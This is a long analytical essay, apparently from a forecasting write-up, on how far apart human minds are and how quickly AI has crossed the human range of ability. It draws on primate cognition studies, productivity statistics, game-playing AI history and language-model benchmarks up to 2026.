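The number of neurons in the cortex helps to explain why animals with bigger brains are not cleverer than we are. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Humans have 12 to 16 billion neurons in the cortex, while whales and elephants have 6 to 11 billion, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). Having fewer cortical neurons is a simpler possible explanation than Bengio's guess that whales and elephants may have hit a wall of complexity.

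Brain size relative to body size is also a poor guide to ability. The human brain is about seven times the size expected for a mammal of our body size and three times the size expected for a primate. But this measure fails to predict whether capuchin monkeys or gorillas do better on mental tasks, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*.

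Cell counts don't show how neurons are connected, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in those connections. He reasons that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an ape's brain fourfold had been enough. The researchers who counted the cells suspect that the energy available from food limited the size of ape brains until our ancestors found a way round the limit. If so, the delay is no evidence that a larger brain of the same design would have been inadequate.

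Yudkowsky also argues that better brain designs must have made additional neurons more valuable to our ancestors. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with fewer neurons, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He accepts that this gives only a rough lower limit on the benefits. It still counts against the claim that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since our lineage needed about four times as much, not a hundred times.

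### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The most thorough attempt to compare the minds themselves is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet learned to read or count in school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

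Physical tasks tested knowledge of space, quantities and causes, for example whether participants could keep track of a hidden reward as cups were moved around. Social tasks tested whether participants could learn by watching, communicate, and work out what someone else saw or intended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
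| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, though each did better on some of them. Given a stick, 74 percent of chimpanzees used it to get a reward that was out of reach, compared with 23 percent of children. Children were better at working out from a sound where a reward was hidden (85 percent versus 61 percent). They were also far ahead on the social tasks, mainly because of social learning, which meant watching someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then solving it the same way. Each participant had only three attempts at this. Without social learning, the children's lead on the social tasks would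 fall from 38 percentage points to 20.

Herrmann and colleagues designed the study to separate two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should lead by a similar amount on both kinds of task. If humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, there should be an age at which children lead only on social tasks. The results fit the second hypothesis much better. They are also evidence against brain size alone as the explanation, because children of two and a half already have brains more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's but did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space or quantities.

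The design has some weaknesses, however. Guessing could produce some correct answers in 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so it may have hidden differences in physical skill. Humans wrote and gave the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues answered that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and that boldness was unrelated to social scores. They were less sure what the children's lead on social tasks meant. Children also did better on tasks that required them to infer a cause before acting, so humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

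Later studies with other species make it hard to measure distance with these scores. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs matched apes and monkeys on the social tasks, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times as large as a mouse lemur's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as great apes on a similar set of tests. We can't use tests that barely separate a lemur from a chimpanzee to work out how many lemur-to-chimpanzee steps would fit between a chimpanzee and a human.

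### Memory for numbers

Chimpanzees seemed to beat people in another 2007 study, by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa at Kyoto University. They taught chimpanzees to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and participants had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80 percent of the trials right, while university students got about 40 percent.

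Ayumu had practised far more than the students. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice in 2009, their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. On this evidence, chimpanzees and humans are about equal at the task. Comparisons between people and AI can mislead in the same way, since a system may have trained on millions of examples of a task that the people are seeing for the first time.

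### Explanations of the human lead

If toddlers and chimpanzees are about equally good at reasoning about space and quantity, the later gap between adults needs an explanation. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, believes the gap starts with children's social skills. Children use these skills to learn language, tool use and eventually mathematics from the people around them, and a child who grew up outside any human culture would acquire few of the abilities we think of as human. Seed and Tomasello (2010) describe these abilities as recent additions to an understanding of the physical world that all primates share.

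The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), with examples of intelligent people who lacked the local culture. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't prepare it the local way, and both men starved. The only survivor lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. In his debate with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008, Hanson also attributed humanity's success mainly to its ability to share and accumulate innovations.

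Culture can turn a small difference in individual ability into a large difference in what species achieve. Suppose each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly from the last one. The skill then passes through 10 people on average before someone loses it. At 95 percent it passes through 20, and at 99 percent through 100. A species that copies slightly better keeps its inventions much longer and has more time to improve them. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland for this effect.

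Yudkowsky gives more of the credit to better reasoning. He argues that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, because a culture can pass on only what its members can grasp. He also admits that nobody can divide the credit precisely. Humans have larger populations, language, writing and better brains, and the more of the Moon landing we attribute to one of these, the less remains for the others.

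The tests on toddlers support culture as the explanation but don't rule out better reasoning, because they could not have detected abilities that develop after the age of two and a half. Culture and reasoning also depend on each other. Chimpanzees can't use a library, and Einstein would not have produced relativity if he had grown up alone on an island.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the step was large but doubts that it is a good guide to engineering. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he writes that evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology" in chimpanzees. It selected for individuals that survived and had offspring, and an inventor whose ideas help the whole group gains little reproductive advantage. Evolution also cannot favor a skill because it will be useful many generations later. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much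 better at science may therefore have been available for a long time. AI developers constantly aim at useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to find such changes as they become possible and to make steadier progress.

Ngo finds this plausible but not convincing. He gives about even odds that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. He considers three reasons why they lack it:

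| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability that it is the main reason |
|---|---|
| It is not very useful without better general and social skills | 40 percent |
| Evolution did not select for it directly | 45 percent |
| It is too complex to acquire without those skills | 15 percent |

Only the middle row fits Christiano's account well. A new word is useless unless someone else understands it, so language is hard to select for. But kin groups have helped other cooperative behaviour to evolve, and chimpanzees help one another. Ngo therefore finds it odd that chimpanzees never developed even a simple language if one would have been so useful.

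He is also less confident than Christiano that developers will avoid evolution's oversights, giving only a 30 percent chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. Many AI researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published their influential critique *Perceptrons* in 1969, but nearly all leading AI now uses them. Developers also choose only the broad design of a network, and an automatic training process fills in the details. That process may reward performance on easily measured tasks instead of the ability developers want, much as evolution selected for having offspring instead of doing science.

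Yudkowsky answers Christiano differently. Evolution selected our ancestors for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also design nuclear power plants. Regardless of what evolution selected for, this shows that some designs allow a small change to give a mind a much wider range of abilities. Christiano's argument is about how suddenly developers will find such designs, and it doesn't rule them out.

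### What the explanations predict for AI

A language model learns from a large part of the written record of human culture, which no chimpanzee can do. If culture explains most of the human lead, AI has already had much of the gain that our ancestors got from it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, makes a similar argument. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass knowledge on, they suddenly had access to a vast amount of learning that had previously gone to waste. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve, because each leading model already uses many times more compute than the one before. On this view, AI should improve quickly but without a sudden leap like ours.

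The same explanation could support large gains for groups of AI systems. People share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, and lose much of it in the process. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who could read one another's thoughts, which is closer to what identical programs could do. But he counters that in a population of a hundred million, going from sharing no knowledge to sharing a little might multiply achievement far more than going from sharing a little to sharing nearly all of it. If so, humans and machines already have most of the benefit of culture, and AI systems would gain less from sharing knowledge more fully.

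If better reasoning explains the human lead over other animals, a better design could take AI far ahead even with the same training data. The clearest evidence would come from areas where AI has no human work to copy. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go and surpassed programs that had studied human games, which shows that human culture need not limit a machine's skill. Unlike science, though, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let the program generate its own training data.

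Christiano's account predicts that useful abilities will arrive in stages, and that weaker systems will have large effects on the world before the strongest ones appear. Developers of language models commonly increase training data in proportion to a model's size, so a model three times larger needs about nine times the compute. On Aschenbrenner's estimate of the growth in effective compute, there were about five or six such triplings between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The models improved greatly over that period, but no single tripling produced a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human. This slightly favours Christiano's account, though a model's parameters are not neurons, and a different kind of design change could still have a much larger effect than a tripling in size.

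### Can the step happen again?

Even if better brains caused the whole step, Premise 3 could still be false, because the step may be one that can happen only once. According to the threshold view, humans have crossed the line between minds that can reason about some things and minds that can reason about anything, and there is no further line. James Miles put the view most boldly in the title of his article, *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being could. On this view, machines could still be faster and remember more, but the difference between them and us could never be like the difference between us and chimpanzees.

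The idea borrows from the Church-Turing thesis, a well-supported thesis in computer science. It implies that any general-purpose computer can, with enough time and memory, carry out any calculation that any other computer can. A laptop can run every program that a supercomputer can, only more slowly. People with pencil and paper can also follow any program's instructions, so they appear to have the same generality. Language offers similar support, since we can invent a word for any new concept we form. Yudkowsky adds that every future technology people have imagined so far seems to be within the reach of human abstract thought, though he notes that this is weak evidence, because we could hardly have imagined technologies beyond that reach.

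His main answer is that the line is too low to matter, since an immortal mouse would also be over it. With endless paper and patience, someone who could not understand linear algebra might carry out by hand every step of a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the simulation still would not. Some people seem unable to learn the subject however long they try, which is hard to explain if every human mind can understand everything. Deutsch could reply that such people lack interest or good teaching rather than ability, and it is difficult to see what experiment would settle that.

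Being able to do something "in principle" can also mean very little in practice. A person who did one step of a calculation every second for eight hours a day would finish about 526 million steps in 50 years, which an ordinary processor does in less than a second. For a problem that needs a trillion steps, being that slow amounts to being unable to solve it alone, even though each step is easy. Machines already do such calculations for us. The threshold view is more convincing where people can use machines as tools than where the machine has to choose which of a trillion steps are worth taking.

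Yudkowsky accepts that humans may have crossed important thresholds, such as the ability to accumulate knowledge. He doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99 percent of the way past them, and he thinks others lie ahead. People can't add new hardware to their brains, rewrite their own thought processes or follow a billion steps of reasoning without an error. A machine that could do all three might gain abilities we lack. This is a good reason to expect further steps, but not to expect the next one to be as large as the last, because gaining language may have been worth more than any later improvement.

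Both sides can cite the fossil record, but it doesn't settle the matter. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that improvements were not becoming harder to find. Neanderthals, however, may have had larger brains than ours, and our own have not been under strong pressure to grow in recent evolutionary history. A supporter of the threshold view could read this as evidence that human-level intelligence is enough. But larger heads make childbirth more dangerous, larger brains need more food, and more intelligent people don't necessarily have more children. None of these limits applies to a machine, so the point at which our brains stopped growing is little evidence of where AI will stop improving.

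## How far apart are ordinary people and the best, and how long did AI take to cross that range?

Yudkowsky's diagram puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, which implies that a machine that keeps improving should pass both at nearly the same time. People can test this prediction without knowing how human brains evolved. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives an example. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

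The prediction could fail because the human range is wide, or because machines cross even a narrow range slowly. It could also come true for a reason unrelated to brains, if developers improve AI fast enough to cross a wide range quickly.

### How much output varies between people

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, William Shockley (1957) found that some research staff published papers at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider spread than in simpler abilities such as running a mile or speaking quickly. The publication rates were lognormal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve.

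The figure of fifty depends on which slow researcher one picks. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case from Shockley's data in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small group wrote a large share of the papers. The ratio of the best researcher's output to that of someone who published nothing is infinite.

People differ much less in most jobs. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a research review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the top tenth of workers in many ordinary jobs produce about a quarter of the output, so on average they each produce about three times as much as other workers. In fields with a wider spread, such as book sales and scientific citations, the top tenth account for between a third and nearly all of the total. At the extreme, about 1 percent of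 the founders in a sample of start-ups held 80 percent of the equity.

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, mentions the common claim that programmers' productivity varies tenfold but notes that others dispute it. Programmers' output is hard to measure, since the one who finishes first may leave bugs for others to fix. AI Impacts also cites one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100.

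O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) concluded in *The Best and the Rest* that individual performance follows a power law rather than a bell curve, based on 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Under a power law, the number of people above a given level falls by the same factor every time that level doubles, so extreme performers are far more common than under a bell curve. In the largest of their five studies, they counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the leading journals of 54 fields, and the power law fitted better than the bell curve in every field.

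That study overstates the case against the bell curve because it included only people who had published at least one article in those journals. The minimum count was therefore one and the average about 1.9, which leaves no room for the lower half of a bell curve. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) objected in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme results may come from the kinds of measures used, and listed seven conditions a measure should meet before anyone draws conclusions about how performance is distributed.

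Aguinis later revised the claim in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017), which compared seven possible distribution shapes on 229 samples. An exponential tail best described 75 percent of them. With such a tail, the number of people falls by the same factor each time the level rises by a fixed amount, so extremes are rarer than under a power law. If output followed such a curve all the way from zero, the top tenth of people would produce about a third of it, which is still a wide spread but doesn't mean that a handful of people do nearly everything.

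### How small advantages multiply

The best scientists produce far more than average ones, even though their brains are nearly the same. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, describes Shockley's explanation, which is that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. The researcher must think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. If the chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, someone who is 50 percent better than average at all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power).

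Montroll and Shlesinger (1982), in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails*, showed that success at any task made up of many independent subtasks is lognormally distributed. They also showed that a very wide lognormal can look like a different heavy-tailed curve, which is one reason statisticians find it hard to tell lognormals from power laws.

A researcher can be far ahead overall without being extraordinary at any single hurdle. Suppose that being one SD above average at a hurdle, as about one person in six is, raises the chance of clearing it by 20 percent. Someone one SD above average at all eight then publishes 4.3 times as much as a typical researcher. If the eight abilities are independent, about one researcher in 430 publishes that much or more. So people could differ little in each part of their thinking, as Yudkowsky believes, and still differ greatly in what they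 achieve.

A wide spread can also arise in other ways. 80,000 Hours points out that a lottery has a few huge winners even though every ticket has the same chance. Readers of the Dynamic Ecology post added that early success attracts money and collaborators, which lead to more success, and that researchers can get past a hurdle they are bad at by working with someone who is good at it. Ability still seems to explain part of the spread in science. According to 80,000 Hours, scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict how much people later publish, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

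*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small advantages matter most near the top. Its example is Einstein, who in 1905 published his work on light quanta, Brownian motion and special relativity while employed full-time at the Swiss patent office. His brain presumably did not need three times the training of an ordinary physics professor's. If he was only a little better at seeing deep connections, a small gain in ability at his level must bring a very large gain in achievement. An AI that reached that level might then advance rapidly even without improving itself. 80,000 Hours offers some support, reporting that the top 1 percent of scientists differ from one another more than scientists in general do.

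Replies to the post dispute what Einstein's record shows. One reader suggested that he made so many discoveries because he was somewhat ahead of everyone else and reached them first. If so, his record is weak evidence of how much more a person achieves with a given absolute gain in ability. Another thought his advantage was creativity rather than brainpower. A third argued that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a small change could unlock the ability in one person. AI developers already train their systems for abstract reasoning, so similar easy gains may not be left.

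The bell curve also counts against the argument. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 8 billion people is typically only about 0.15 SDs ahead of the second best. If each SD doubles output, as in the earlier lognormal example, the best person produces only about 11 percent more than the runner-up. For a lone genius to be far ahead of all rivals, output would have to rise much more steeply with ability, or the whole prize would have to go to whoever arrives first. The second explanation is simpler, and it would also favour an AI only slightly better than the best physicist.

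### Why similar brains need not mean a short step

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, argues against the reasoning behind the diagram. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl. Someone building a first vehicle would be wrong to expect that once it matches the slowest car, it will soon match the fastest, because a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Repairing it takes an afternoon, while designing a rocket car from nothing took about two centuries. Similarly, a person of low ability may have the full design of a genius with some faults in it, and an AI developer who has matched that person's performance has not acquired the design.

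Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI outperformed the dead brain long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon outperform the living one. When a reader objected that a dead brain has no electrical activity, she replied that this was her point, since two brains can have similar structures and still differ in something essential.

She also explains why people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, natural selection gradually removes them, and the balance between the two determines how widely people vary. The spread is therefore weak evidence of how much engineering separates an average mind from a brilliant one, unless the damage done by a typical mutation happens to match the difficulty of a typical improvement.

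The reader who raised the point about electrical activity also asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace answered that the leading AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that developers who put great effort into it were unlikely to have a good design but only broken copies of it. This is probably right generally, though a fault in training can hold back a good AI model until someone finds it. Her argument shows that the similarity of human brains is no reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. For that she used the historical record, in which AI took decades to get from mediocre to top human play in one game after another.

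Alexander had used Go as evidence for the diagram in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Grace's broader data persuaded him that AI usually crosses the human range slowly, and he looked for an explanation that would still be compatible with the intuition behind the diagram.

He accepted that harmful mutations make people differ, but they don't explain why the human range should be large compared with the distance from a mouse to a person. So he considered whether the brain is built for purposes other than tasks like chess and arithmetic. People catch balls easily, yet most can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compared this to a child whose expensive gaming computer can run only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. A bad chess player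 may be using almost none of the brain's power on the game. Driving seemed to him to contradict this. It depends on seeing and moving, which brains are built for, yet in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

Perhaps, then, machines spend years at a human level only on average, because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander found it odd that the average lands within the human range so often. One of his readers gave a good explanation, that people hold contests with computers only where both sides have a chance, and not, for example, in spreadsheet calculations.

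Alexander's last possibility is that the range really is enormous. He invented a scale much like the one in his FAQ, with chimpanzees at 20, the village idiot at 50 and Einstein at 200. A steadily improving machine would spend most of its time on this scale within the human range. As a rough check he used brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, compared with 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The human range is almost as wide as the gap between the smallest of those men's brains and the largest chimpanzee's. This is weak support, because toddlers with brains twice the size of a chimpanzee's did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks. Alexander leaned towards this explanation mostly because he could think of no better one. It also worried him, because if evolution stretched intelligence that far in so short a time, developers may be able to scale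 it up easily, as one makes a bigger hydrogen bomb by adding hydrogen.

### How long AI took on particular tasks

AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to cross the human range by finding the first year a program reached the level of a beginner and the first year one matched the best humans. The table adds poker and diagnosing an eye disease, for which the starting points are higher.

| Task | Starting level reached | Top level reached | Years |
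|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996 (just below experts) | 2016 | 20 |
| Limit poker | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 |
| Classifying images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess figure of 49 years comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Its starting date rests on a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who rated a 1957 program at about 800 without giving a source. The end date is the year when a program, Rybka, first had a rating on the Swedish list above the highest any human has ever had. Ending with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 instead would give 40 years. Over 49 years, each 200-point step took nearly five years on average.

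*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the skill of early programs, which rarely played in tournaments. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, but Grace could not establish how much earlier they had reached that level. The first Go program dates from 1968, so AI took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range.

The records for draughts are poorer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* draws mostly on Wikipedia and reports several discrepancies there. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and in 1962 it beat a player who became champion of Connecticut four years later. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness, so it was close to the best human but had not beaten him.

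The StarCraft estimate is the least certain of the games. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) puts the total at 21 years, with a starting date based on conversations with people who write programs for the game. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. The early programs played the original game, while AlphaStar played its sequel. Scientific American reported that critics considered the matches unfair. By October 2019 an improved AlphaStar could beat 99.8 percent of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

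StarCraft also shows how much the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on effort. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the announcement of DeepMind's project to November 2016, so a well-funded team needed about two years to beat a professional, after others had worked on the problem for nearly two decades.

Outside games, Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* examines how well software finds signs of eye damage in photographs. In 1996 a program caught 88 percent of cases and correctly cleared 84 percent of healthy patients, while eye specialists averaged 82 and 95 percent. In 2016 a Google system matched the specialists, catching 97.5 percent of cases and clearing 93 percent of healthy patients. These results are twenty years apart, though Johnson says the progress took about ten. By the dates,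 AI took as long to go from just below the experts to their level as it took to go from beginner to professional in StarCraft.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers the one fast crossing. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. Five people, some from AI Impacts and some friends of theirs, set the untrained human level, with a median error rate of 19 percent. One person who had practised on several hundred images set the trained level, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. A program passed the untrained level in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and another passed the trained level in 2015, with 4.5 percent.

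*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, also the source of the poker dates, treats the same 5.1 percent as the level of an average human. By its dates, AI reached beginner level in 2013, average level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017. Nobody knows how well a very talented person would do after years of practice, because people don't compete at sorting photographs.

The human range in this task also looks much narrower than in chess. Going from 81 percent right to 94.9 percent multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.4, which equals 256 Elo points, or 1.3 steps of 200 points, compared with about ten steps for the chess range. At its pace in chess, AI would have taken six years to climb 1.3 steps, so it crossed this range only about twice as fast.

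In both cases, the bottom of the range is a person who hasn't practised but may be very intelligent. Even a brilliant physicist who has just learned the rules of chess starts near 800. These ranges therefore include what people learn through practice, while Yudkowsky's line is about the minds that do the learning, so a slow crossing is weaker evidence against his diagram than it first appears. However, there is no record of how AI crossed a range of pure ability, because no test measures one.

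### Language models

Language models have crossed much of the human range in mathematics far faster than programs did in chess. Aschenbrenner described GPT-3 (2020) as able to do only very simple arithmetic and GPT-4 (2023) as comparable to a smart high-school student. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved (QbitAI, September 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). Reaching this level took about six years from simple arithmetic and three and a half from the level of a high-school student.

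The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The correction explains little of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the early score on the rest would have been only about 9 percent.

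In log-odds, the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent equals almost six steps of 200 Elo points. It took 14 months, while each such step in chess took nearly five years. The pace was therefore about twenty times faster, though this comparison is rough because winning at chess is different from solving a fixed set of problems. It is also unclear which part of the human range these scores cover. An average person would solve none of the problems, and a mathematician who could solve those in one field would probably fail most of the others. A model that solves all of them therefore has more breadth than any single human, but this doesn't show that it is better than the best specialist at specialist work.

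In programming, the most widely used measure does not include the average person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released two and a half years later. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The figures show very fast progress, but they do not show when AI passed a median programmer or whether it has passed the best one.

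SWE-bench Verified, another popular programming test, turned out to be faulty. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that models had seen some of the test's problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent of them had checks that rejected correct answers. The first fault raises models' scores and the second lowers them, so a crossing date based on this test could be too early or too late.

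While models were approaching the top of the mathematics test, they were still near the bottom of one that people find easy. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules players must work out, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored half a percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on its standard set-up and 99.9 percent on one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Alexander's explanation of uneven abilities fits language models well, because no single position on his scale could have described them in spring 2026.

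Models trail experts most clearly in open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that a person still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's own agents completed successfully. Shockley's hurdles may help to explain these results. Being superhuman at working on a problem helps a model little if it is poor at choosing problems or recognising worthwhile results, because the chances of clearing each hurdle multiply.

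### Compute and the choice of tests

The compute behind AI now grows much faster than it used to, so the faster crossing in mathematics doesn't show that the human range there is narrow. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became about 24 million times faster during the 49 years of the chess crossing. Aschenbrenner's estimates imply that the effective compute of language models grew between 13-fold and 32-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At that rate, a 24-million-fold increase takes five to seven years, and language models took about six to get from simple arithmetic to FrontierMath. The match is partly luck, since the chess figure leaves out improvements in programming and the two tasks have little in common. But it shows how faster growth in compute can shorten a crossing from half a century to less than a decade.

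The same figures suggest that the crossing the diagram implies is too fast. In Alexander's sample, the largest human brain was 1.4 times the size of the smallest. If the difference between weak and brilliant people mattered to AI developers about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute, models would cross the human range in under two months. AI took longer than that on every task above. Yudkowsky could answer that his argument is about the design of brains and not their size, but then the diagram can't be used to predict how long a developer will need, which is Grace's objection.

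The strongest evidence for a sudden crossing comes from a single training run. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and after three days of practice against itself it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It passed every human player within a week. Go programs as a whole had taken decades to do this, because researchers first had to find a design that could learn so well. Once such a design exists for another task, people may get no warning from weaker versions of the same system, although they will probably have seen weaker systems of other kinds.

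The choice of test also affects how quickly AI appears to cross the human range. Researchers write a new test when models have mastered the old one, and they aim it just above what models can do. Such a test covers a narrow range of difficulty, so scores can rise from almost nothing to almost full marks in a year or two. Chess ratings, by contrast, put everyone from beginners to Carlsen on one scale. Testing people of every level and successive language models on one broad set of mathematics problems over several years would give a crossing time comparable to the one for chess, but nobody has done this.

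A crossing within days, as in Alexander's illustration, has no precedent for a whole field of research on any of these tasks, but a crossing within several years does. Several years is therefore the better guess for the work in which AI still trails the experts, as long as compute keeps growing at its recent pace and machines don't start to improve in a new way, for example by redesigning themselves. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times would be less informative if they did.

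## How do forecasters use gaps between humans to measure steps beyond them?

Forecasters have no precedent for how far AI will go after it matches the best researchers, so several of them use a gap they can observe as a unit of measurement. This is the gap between the median professional in a field and the best one. On this scale, a machine could be one, two or three gaps above the best human.

The gap between people who do the same job has some advantages over the comparison with a mouse. Forecasters can ask colleagues how much better the best of them is, and the gap covers the range of ability just below the one forecasters want to predict.

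### The milestones in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI gradually taking over AI research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the scenario's final stretch, from the automation of coding to superintelligence. They assume that OpenBrain reaches the first of four milestones in March 2027 and gets no additional computing power for training after that.

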